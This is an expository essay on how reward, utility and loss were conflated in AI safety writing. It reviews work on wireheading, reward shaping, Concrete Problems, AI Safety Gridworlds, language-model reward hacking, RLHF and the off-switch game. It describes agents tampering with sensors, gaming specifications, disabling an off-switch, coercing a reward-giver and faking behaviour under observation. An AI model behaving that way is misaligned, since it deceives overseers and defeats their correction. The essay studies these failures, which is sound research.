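He also states that he argues by examples and has not proved that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. He does prove that an agent will not modify its utility function if the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, the discount factor is constant, and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues found this too weak for safety because it shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Under their two conditions, essentially every optimal policy leaves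 the agent unmodified.

The harder limitation is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the function should refer to. Hibbard's example is a function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find something in its learned model that matches "John Smith" and something that matches his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thought designers would know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match. This resembles his answer to Yudkowsky about smiles, and the same objection applies, because a description can also match the wrong thing. In the lamp example, the agent's model contains both the lamp and the camera reading, so a description meant for the lamp could match the reading instead.

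### When the model changes

A goal described in terms of an agent's model of the world may stop matching anything when the agent improves that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, or no reference to atoms at all, so the goal no longer assigns a value to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in a model.

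Reward maximizers don't have this problem, because an agent's inputs remain the same kind of thing however its theory of the world changes. AIXI, for example, can keep adding up its rewards whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc recognized this but rejected the solution because designers care about changes in the world, and reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

He suggested translating the goal instead. The agent looks for a mapping from states of the new model to states of the old one that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible, then values each new state according to what it maps to. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, but which it then discovers has five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. In the best of them, each end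 of the new corridor mapped to the corresponding end of the old one, so the translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The correspondence is less exact in the middle of the corridor, where the same solution matches the new third cell to the old second cell with a weight of 0.503 and to the old third cell with a weight of 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the translation would give a value of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the new third. It is unclear whether the agent's owner would agree with those values. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models, and presented it as a way to open the subject.

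### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter tried to keep the convenience of reward without making reward the goal. In their scheme, *value reinforcement learning*, a person with an unknown utility function *u* looks at the state of the world *s* and sends the utility *u*(*s*) as a reward. The agent treats the reward *r* it receives as evidence about *u* and tries to make *u*(*s*) high. But the agent's actions can alter its sensor, so that *r* no longer equals what the person sent.

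On its own, the change achieves nothing. When the agent is in state *s* and reads a reward *r*, it discards every candidate utility function that gives *s* some other value. All of the remaining candidates have *u*(*s*) = *r*, so their average is

$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r$$

where *C* is the agent's probability for each candidate. Its expected utility equals its expected reward, and it behaves exactly like a reinforcement learner.

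Their chess example shows how this goes wrong. The agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 on both. The agent can make its evidence point to a goal it can easily meet by losing on purpose and fixing its sensor to read 1. That reading rules out the first function, so losing now appears to be worth 1.

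Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, the probability of *reading* each reward equals the probability that the agent's beliefs about *u* give to that reward. Losing with a sensor rigged to read 1 is forbidden, because a reading of 1 would be certain, while the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an accurate sensor is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0. Designers don't have to list the forms of tampering in advance, because the rule detects them from the agent's own predictions.

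In a toy experiment with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state where its sensor read 3. The restricted agent took only allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with a working sensor. The result applies to agents that take one action and receive one reward. It also requires the agent's beliefs about utility to agree with its predictions of reward wherever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter offered only partial methods for ensuring this.

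They also found a gap in the argument that utility over states prevents wireheading. The sensor is part of the world, so its condition is part of the state. Let *u*′(*s*) be the reward that the person sends in state *s*, and let *d<sub>s</sub>* be what the sensor does to it there. Then

$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

is a legitimate utility function over states of the world, and it is highest when the sensor is stuck at its maximum. An agent with this function models the world accurately, evaluates the state itself, and wireheads. In a value learner the problem is worse. This function correctly predicts every reward the agent will ever read, whether or not the sensor is honest, so no evidence from the rewards can rule it out. The designers can only hope that the agent started out thinking it very improbable.

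The gap closes if every candidate utility function ignores the condition of the sensor. To write such functions, designers must know which part of the agent's representation of the world stands for the sensor. Everitt and Hutter thought that part would be very hard to identify in a system as opaque as a neural network. Hibbard told them privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit from functions that ignore the sensor, but they thought much the same argument against wireheading applied to both.

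### An objective the designer writes

In each of these designs, people specify an objective, or a rule for learning one, and the agent plans to maximize it. Dewey's three formulas use the same planner, so he could replace reward with utility by changing one term. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal, the machine also maximizes a reward function, but one that only its human partner knows.

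The proposals therefore left in place the belief that a reinforcement learner's goal is reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward" and assumes that advanced AI will have a utility function over states of affairs, citing Dewey and Hibbard. Dewey's argument was about agents defined by a formula, but the paper applies the claim to existing software, much of which chose its actions without using any such formula.

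The theorems about keeping a goal also do not cover training. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard algorithms such as Q-learning do not modify the policy in their sense. These algorithms change how an agent responds to each situation as it learns, but Everitt and colleagues count the whole learning process as one fixed policy that maps histories to actions. Their result concerns whether an agent that has a utility function will keep it, and a network trained with REINFORCE may not have one. Its designers can put a utility function in the program that scores its behaviour, but they have no way to write one into the weights.

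## Reward, utility and loss treated as one thing

Designers can write a score into the program that trains a network. Between about 2008 and 2019, many authors often used "reward function", "utility function", "objective" and "loss" interchangeably, both for that score and for any goal the trained system might have. Treating a network's reward function as its utility function made it seem true by definition that a network trained on reward has reward as its goal, with no need to examine what training did to it.

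### Four words for a score

In his 2008 article on AI drives, Omohundro called a faked pleasure signal "counterfeit utility", as if a genuine signal were utility itself. In 2011, Ring and Orseau used a planning formula in which the latest reward was one possible utility function. This was legitimate for their agents, but it gave readers a notation in which reward is a kind of utility.

Textbooks used the terms in similar ways. The 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes an agent's utility function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure", the external standard designers use to judge the agent. In *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville list the terms objective, cost, loss and error function, and write that "we use these terms interchangeably". *Finite Markov Decision Processes*,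 the third chapter of the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, introduces rewards as the signal used "to define the agent's goal".

Safety researchers adopted this vocabulary. The abstract of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) classifies reward hacking as a problem of "having the wrong objective function". Even *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which argued that trained systems might have goals of their own, called the reward used in training "the base objective". This usage is still common. An undated explainer by Raschka, *What is the difference between a cost function and a loss function*, gives maximizing total reward and minimizing squared error as two examples of optimizing an objective function. This is correct as a remark about optimization, but it leaves out who or what is doing the optimizing.

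Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, asked in April 2018 whether reward and utility functions are different or "actually the same thing". He asked because he and his colleagues relied on theory that was mostly about utility functions, while reinforcement learning used rewards. In *Utility versus Reward function* he defined a reward function over histories of actions and observations and a utility function over whole worlds, and he noted that an agent does not "receive" utility. If the agent knows how many steps it has left, the two are equivalent in the sense that every function of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that would lead a maximizer to choose the same policies.

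The equivalence is only partial if the process has no last step. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent takes action *a* forever and 0 if it ever takes action *b*. Armstrong's method of converting utility into reward gives the agent reward for changes in its expected utility, calculated as if it would follow a fixed reference policy from then on. If that policy always takes *b*, the expected utility is 0 throughout, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer *a*. Armstrong's theorems also assume that agents calculate every expected value exactly. They compare the behavior of a reward maximizer with that of a utility maximizer, so they do not apply to a network whose weights were merely adjusted using reward.

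### Adding a constant

A utility function ranks outcomes, and adding the same number to all its values doesn't change any choice, including choices between gambles. If a clean office is worth 10 and a half-clean one 9, adding 1 to both leaves the clean office ahead by the same amount. But an agent receives reward at every step, so adding 1 to each reward adds more to a long course of action than to a short one, and this can change which one the agent chooses.

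Suppose that the office robot can take either of two routes, that it gets no reward along the way, and that there is no discounting. Route A takes 2 steps and ends with a reward of 10. Route B takes 5 steps and ends with a reward of 9. Adding 1 to the reward at every step has this effect:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Original return | 10 | 9 |
| Return with 1 added per step | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |

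Route B is now better than route A, and any constant above 1/3 would have the same effect. A designer who thought of the reward function as a utility function would consider the change harmless, but the new optimal policy would send the robot on the longer route.

Sutton and Barto ask in a pair of exercises whether adding a constant to every reward matters. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1, adding *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the value of every situation, so comparisons between situations don't change. In a task that ends, such as escaping from a maze, they may change. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox says a constant is harmless if all the possible trajectories from each situation have the same length. He also includes a table of equivalent terms from different fields, in which utility corresponds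 to the return and reward has no counterpart in utility theory. Adding 1 to each *return*, instead of each reward, would have left route A ahead by 11 to 10.

### Which changes leave the best policy alone

Engineers often want to change a reward function because a robot that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may take very long to learn anything. Adding rewards to guide it is called *reward shaping*, and it can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm on teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, so it ended up circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

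Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. For every move from a situation *s* to a situation *s*′, the agent then gets the additional reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With this addition, the optimal policies are exactly the ones that were optimal before. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any path. Starting from *s*<sub>0</sub>, their discounted sum is

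$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

and no choice the agent makes can affect the potential of the place where it started. In Klassen's simplified version of the bicycle task, the agent gains 3 for each step towards the goal and loses 3 for each step away, so riding in a full circle earns no bonus.

For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the usual safeguard of giving every final state a potential of 0. This also explains the two routes. When γ is below 1, adding *c* to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −*c*/(1 − γ) in every state. This equivalence fails for tasks that end, because their final states must have a potential of 0.

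Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards for transitions, apart from the positive linear rescaling familiar from utility theory, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterized all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies. Because many reward functions share the same optimal policies, an observer who knew exactly how an optimal agent behaves could not tell which of them its designers had used.

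### Reward as a teaching schedule

Two rewards with the same optimal policies can still train a system very differently, which is why shaping can be useful. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each situation. He proved that adding the shaping reward has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by Φ. Given the same experiences, a learner with the shaping reward and a learner with the raised estimates make identical updates. They also choose their next actions with the same probabilities, if they choose by comparing estimates.

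If the initial estimates are too low, the learner may need time exponential in the number of situations and actions before it first finds the goal. In a deterministic environment, estimates that are too high keep this time polynomial. A badly chosen Φ can therefore prevent any realistic training run from finding the optimal policy, even though it leaves that policy unchanged.

In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can still make learning harder. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, found that standard methods with discounting performed much worse after a constant shift in the rewards. They illustrate the cause with a loop of three situations in which one of the three moves earns 3 and the others earn nothing. With γ at 0.99, the values of the situations are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so a learner has to estimate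 numbers near 100 accurately enough to notice differences of 1 or 2. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which keeps the differences the same but makes them much easier to learn.

A reward function therefore both defines a task, by ranking policies according to their expected return, and guides training, by determining which updates the policy gets and when. Engineers often design it with training in mind. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. In a typical scheme, a drive that earns 4 for progress and loses 1 for the crash totals 3, while the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine functions they could check this way gave the crash the higher return.

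If those seven reward functions were utility functions, they would describe the preferences of reckless people, but nobody supposes that the engineers were reckless. When Knox and colleagues asked by email, all eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error, changing the reward until the trained behaviour looked right. That process does not make the functions safe, because another algorithm or a longer training run might find the policies that they rank too highly.

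### A classifier and its loss

Suppose engineers train a network to sort the robot's camera images into trash and handwritten notes. The network takes in an image and outputs a probability for each label. The training program computes a loss, commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The program then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights. The network receives only the image, and it need not contain anything that represents the loss. After training, nobody needs to compute the loss again.

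The same problem can be written as reinforcement learning. The image is the situation, the label is the action, the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends after one step. In Sutton and Barto's terms this agent can be "myopic", with a discount factor of 0, and lose nothing by it, because its actions affect only the immediate reward. The expected reward for an image is then *p*, and its gradient is

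$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$$

On average, a REINFORCE update points in the same direction as the supervised update but is only *p* times as large, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. When *p* is 0.01, the REINFORCE update moves the weights a hundredth as far for the same step size. A classifier that is always right does best on both reward and loss, but a network trained on reward learns more slowly.

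Few people would say that the first classifier wants low loss. Calling it an agent and its accuracy a reward gives it no new inputs or abilities, so the new wording cannot give it a desire for reward. This argument has limited application to robots. A classifier's answer does not affect which image it sees next, so it cannot use its answers to gain control of the scoring. A robot that acts over many steps can drive to the reward button, and doing so may teach it things that a one-step task could not.

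| | What it scores | What uses the number | Effect of adding 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A single step | The training algorithm, or an agent that plans by reward, such as AIXI | Can change the best policy if tasks vary in length, and can slow learning if they do not |
| Utility | An outcome or a whole history | An agent that plans by it, or an observer who describes the agent's choices | None |
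| Loss | A network's output on training data | The procedure that adjusts the weights | None, because a constant has no gradient |

### One passage rewritten

Sutton and Barto wrote in 1998 that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward", and they kept the sentence in the 2018 edition. They infer that designers must choose rewards so that maximizing them also achieves the designers' goals. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. They conclude that the program should be rewarded only for winning.

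With the terms kept apart, the passage might read:

The training algorithm changes the policy in ways that tend to raise its expected return. To get a policy that does what we want, we need rewards that rank such policies above the others and lead this algorithm, from this starting point, to one of them. What the trained policy aims at, if anything, is a separate question.

The advice about chess mostly still holds. A reward for taking pieces can rank a losing policy above a winning one, so there is good reason to avoid it. But the rewritten version also shows a problem with rewarding only wins. A beginner that loses every game gets the same score whatever it does, so it learns very little about which of its moves were better. A footnote in the textbook recommends putting knowledge such as the usefulness of taking pieces into the initial policy or value function instead. The theorem of Ng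 and colleagues provides another solution. The program may earn reward for taking pieces as long as the potential returns to 0 at the end of the game, which cancels whatever it gained.

The rewriting weakens Bostrom's prediction in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learners would probably wirehead, because the prediction depends on the claim about motive that the rewriting removes. Sutton and Barto were only giving advice about choosing rewards, which didn't require that claim.

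### Was it only loose talk?

When Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not a kind of utility, several researchers replied that they had already understood this and had been using shorthand. Good evidence supports them. In 1999, Ng and colleagues had distinguished the changes that are safe for rewards from those familiar in utility theory. Sutton and Barto put the word "informally" before their statement that the agent's goal is to maximize reward. Russell and Norvig considered what follows *if* an agent's utility function agrees with the outside measure, so they allowed that it might not. Engineers who adjust a reward by trial and error also act as if they know it is a tool for shaping a policy.

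Writers who understood one of these distinctions could miss the next. In 2011, Dewey carefully separated reward from utility but still took reinforcement learners to be reward maximizers by definition.

The shorthand also hid information from readers. Of the eight driving papers in Knox's review that used shaping and described their rewards fully enough to analyse, none explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the rewards that defined the task, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Some people were misled, including, by their own accounts, Turner and one of the critics who thought he had exaggerated how common the mistake was.

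Two recollections can't show how many researchers held the mistaken view, and nobody seems to have measured it. The defence is probably right about most reinforcement learning researchers, since their results seldom depended on a trained policy's goals. It is much weaker for writers on risk, whose predictions often did depend on them.

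## Reinforcement learning in the first empirical safety agendas, 2016 to 2018

In 2016 machine learning researchers began to publish safety problems that they could study by training real programs, and they framed most of them as reinforcement learning problems. Reinforcement learning had just had its best-known successes. DeepMind had trained a network to play dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Reinforcement learning also gave researchers a formal language for agents, so they could express a worry about future machines in terms of states, actions and rewards and test it on an existing algorithm.

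In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out an agenda of five research problems. They wanted to discuss accidents in ordinary machine learning without invoking superintelligence, which they thought led to needless speculation. They expected reinforcement learning to make these problems more pressing because its agents act on their surroundings, whereas a speech recognizer only produces an output for people to use.

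### Five problems for a cleaning robot

They illustrated each problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What is wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker |
| Reward hacking | An easy, unintended solution maximizes the reward | Disable its vision so that it finds no messes |
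| Scalable oversight | The right reward is too expensive to compute often | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The reward is right, but trying things out does damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The reward is right, but training did not cover the new situation | Wash an office pet with soap |

*Concrete Problems* attributes side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective function, one whose maximization does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This claim about the optimal policy is useful because it identifies failures that more training cannot fix. The obvious fixes can also backfire. For example, if designers penalize a robot for every way an office differs from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

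Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking as a solution that formally maximizes the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent", and they call it a generalization of wireheading. The term covers exploiting a badly chosen reward, as when a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. It also covers tampering with the reward itself, as when a game-playing agent alters the sensor that records its score. *Concrete Problems* warns that when a person issues the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

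A single name suited engineers because they see the same symptom in each case, an agent that earns high reward without doing its task. But the cases require different things of the agent. A robot could get into the habit of pouring away bleach after an accidental spill earned it reward. It probably couldn't learn to threaten its supervisor in the same way, because nobody would let it practise a few hundred times. To make such threats, it would probably have to foresee the reward and want it.

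Amodei and colleagues often write as if every agent wants reward. They call a bug that yields high reward a valid strategy "from the agent's point of view", and they expect an agent that has found an easy source of reward not to "be inclined to stop". A network trained with REINFORCE might also continue, but only because each update makes the rewarded behavior more likely.

Some of the proposed remedies also depend on what the agent is like. Penalizing an agent for planning to replace its reward function works only if the agent plans. Hiding how the reward is generated would hinder an agent that schemes, but an agent can acquire a habit by accident without that knowledge. Capping the reward rules out extreme rewards but doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers could also plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and shut the agent down if it exploited the weakness, although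 a capable agent might recognize the trap.

*Concrete Problems* also called for experiments, including environments that naturally include a delusion box. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) checks three of the original definitions against real cases and still describes the original list as a commonly cited taxonomy.

### A visible score and a hidden one

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine environments built at DeepMind. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. In several of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Every environment has a reward function *R*, which the agent receives, and a performance function *R*\*, which measures what the designers want but which the agent never sees. Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem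 when the two functions differ and a robustness problem when they are identical, in which case the difficulty is earning the reward at all.

The tomato-watering environment is a small delusion box. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered. One cell contains a bucket that the agent can put over its head, after which every tomato looks watered. The hidden measure counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

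Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on each grid for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C adjusts a policy directly, like REINFORCE. Rainbow estimates the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In four environments, both learned to earn high reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure. They stood in the bucket cell, pushed a box where nobody could retrieve it, went back and forth over one tile of a race track, and took a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor was absent.

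The algorithms differed in the off-switch environment. The way to the goal leads through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, and a detour leads to a button that disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, puts the direct route at 8 steps and the detour at 12. An agent that presses the button always earns 50 − 12 = 38. An agent that ignores it earns 42 or, if frozen, −100, for an average of

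$$0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -29$$

The optimal policy presses the button. A2C learned to press it, but Rainbow did not. Rainbow estimates the value of each action as if the agent could act as well as possible from then on, so being overridden does not lower its estimates. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had predicted this in 2016 for algorithms of that type.

The same feature reduced Rainbow's reward in another grid, where drinking a flask of whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow estimated the value of drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards, so it drank and ended up with less reward. A version with a different update rule learned to avoid the flask. These small results show that two algorithms given the same reward can learn different behaviour, and that knowing the optimal policy is not enough to predict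 which behaviour an algorithm will learn.

Leike and colleagues nevertheless argued that specification problems deserve higher priority, because any agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem but none to correct a faulty reward. Rainbow had the incentive to overcome the robustness problem with the whisky but did not respond to it. Leike and colleagues also reported that getting the algorithms to maximize even the visible reward took considerable tuning.

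"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) reports that agents in the tomato-watering grid "happily modify their observations" by stepping on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The agents had visited the bucket during training and received reward there, like an office robot that bumps into its reward button. Because their final behaviour was measured in the same grid, an acquired habit and a desire for reward would have looked the same.

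### The grids with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran all nine environments with four language models. The models received the grid as text, along with their position and the available moves. The prompts did not mention the goal, the rewards or any safety requirement. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are the average scores in three of the environments, with visible reward first and hidden performance second:

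| Model | Tomato watering | Absent supervisor | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 / 3.64 | 14.81 / 0.41 | −18.98 / −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 / 3.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 9.43 / 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 / 5.01 | 22.49 / 5.39 | −19.94 / −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 / 3.78 | 25.80 / 12.30 | 24.07 / 48.42 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without any training on the task, but the gaps are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In the absent-supervisor grid, crossing a certain tile carries a penalty of 30, which is missing from the visible reward in the half of episodes without a supervisor. An agent that crossed the tile every time would show a gap of about 15, close to what all four models show. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were ignoring a penalty they had not been told about,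 even when it reduced their visible reward. An agent seeking reward would have taken the longer route when the supervisor was present.

Models could also appear safe by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27 in the off-switch grid because it mistook the freezing cell for an object to collect. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and also earned more visible reward. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

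The training experiments are better evidence about reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in four of the grids. Before training, all four scored near the floor, with no comparable gap between visible reward and hidden performance. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on visible reward and 25 on hidden performance in the absent-supervisor grid, although that run had not fully converged. In the boat race, the two largest models reached about 22 on visible reward and 0 on hidden performance. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for randomness did not remove the problem.

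They blame a failure to explore, because the models settled on the shortcut before finding the safe path. That can't be the whole explanation, because without a supervisor the safe path earns less visible reward than the shortcut. A model that found the safe path would still get more reward for leaving it. Exploration matters more in the island grid, where reward and performance agree. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and kept them from losing more reward by wandering. Training increased their reward, but they still missed most of what was available, since reaching the goal would have earned about 45.

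### Learning the reward from people

If the reward is the problem, designers can try to learn a better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on tasks for which nobody had written a reward function. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign a reward r̂ to each step so that its totals account for these choices:

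$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

If the predicted reward totals 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 73%. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted reward, and the person judges new clips as the policy's behaviour changes.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 human comparisons, collected in less than an hour. In simulated robotics tasks that did have a known reward, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the reward itself. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. Engineers later applied the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

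The predictor could capture only part of the true reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They therefore concluded that people must keep giving feedback throughout training.

In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program with access to the true reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward predictor assigned reward to behaviour that usually led to reward later. Reward shaping has the same benefit, which is hard to explain if a reward function is only a description of what the agent should want.

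In 2018 Leike and other researchers at DeepMind turned learning from human feedback into a long-term plan called *reward modeling*. One network would learn from a user's feedback what the user wants, and another would learn by reinforcement how to achieve it. When work was too difficult for the user to judge alone, agents trained the same way would help evaluate it.

### When the reading is wrong

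A learned reward still has to reach the agent through sensors and software. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward Ṙ(*s*) of a state from the observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where *C<sub>s</sub>* is whatever corruption occurs in that state. A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then always reads 1. The formula covers this accident, a deliberate hijacking and a badly specified reward alike.

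Without assumptions about the corruption function *C*, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking a cake. These rewards may be correct or inverted. The robot gets the same data either way, so it behaves the same way, and any strategy that does well in one case does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

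An agent that treats the reward it observes only as evidence about the true reward, as value learners do, can still settle permanently on a bad state, even if at most two states are corrupt. With 100 states at risk, it can lose 99% of the achievable reward.

Everitt and colleagues propose two solutions. The first lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most *q* states are corrupt, a majority vote among reports from more than 2*q* different states gives the correct answer. A report from one state known to be safe is also enough. The second has the agent choose at random among many high-reward states instead of taking the highest. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and high rewards are common, this loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward.

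These results concern agents that maximize expected reward exactly. Everitt and colleagues justify this idealization by arguing that, at least for simple tasks, much of the software in use would find the best policy with enough training. Earlier writers usually left this premise unstated.

### A partner who knows the reward

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which changed what the agent maximizes. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both try to maximize the person's reward function. Only the person knows that function, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does.

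Their *off-switch game* applies this to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person would stop the action only if it were harmful, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot waits and leaves the switch alone. If the person decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 30%. A robot certain that the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

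Researchers disagreed about whether such a robot could wirehead. Some thought it would have no incentive to corrupt its own evidence, but Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which it consistently misreads the person's actions in one state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and stays. They conceded that this example was more contrived than the equivalent for an ordinary reinforcement learner.

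Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of this framework in which the person acts only by stating preferences. That description fits the task, but the robot in the off-switch game defers because it is defined as pursuing the person's reward. The backflipping policy is a network that an algorithm adjusted using predicted rewards, and the argument for deference applies to it only if training gave it the same aim.

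### Whose goal is the reward?

Researchers could now build a faulty reward, train an agent on it and measure the damage, which the older arguments about superintelligence had not allowed. But they almost always asked whether the reward was right. Leike and colleagues wrote that if a predictor learned the hidden performance measure, "the specification problem would disappear". That follows from their definition, but an agent trained on a correct reward can still behave badly. In their lava grid, the reward was correct, but they moved a bridge by one cell between training and testing. The Rainbow and A2C agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test, sometimes running straight into the lava.

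*Concrete Problems* treats failures under a correct objective as failures of knowledge, cases where "we would get the correct behavior were the system to have perfect beliefs". This assumes that the trained system has the objective as its goal. An office robot that had learned to pursue button presses instead of cleaning up trash could have perfect beliefs about its surroundings and still leave the floor dirty.

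A few passages come close to the question of what goal a trained system would itself have. Leike and colleagues worry that a capable agent could "fake" its way through tests and behave differently once deployed, although in their absent-supervisor grid the reward produces that behaviour. Amodei and colleagues suggest training agents for "goal transparency", so that an observer can tell what an agent is trying to do, but the goal they propose to decode from its actions is its reward function.

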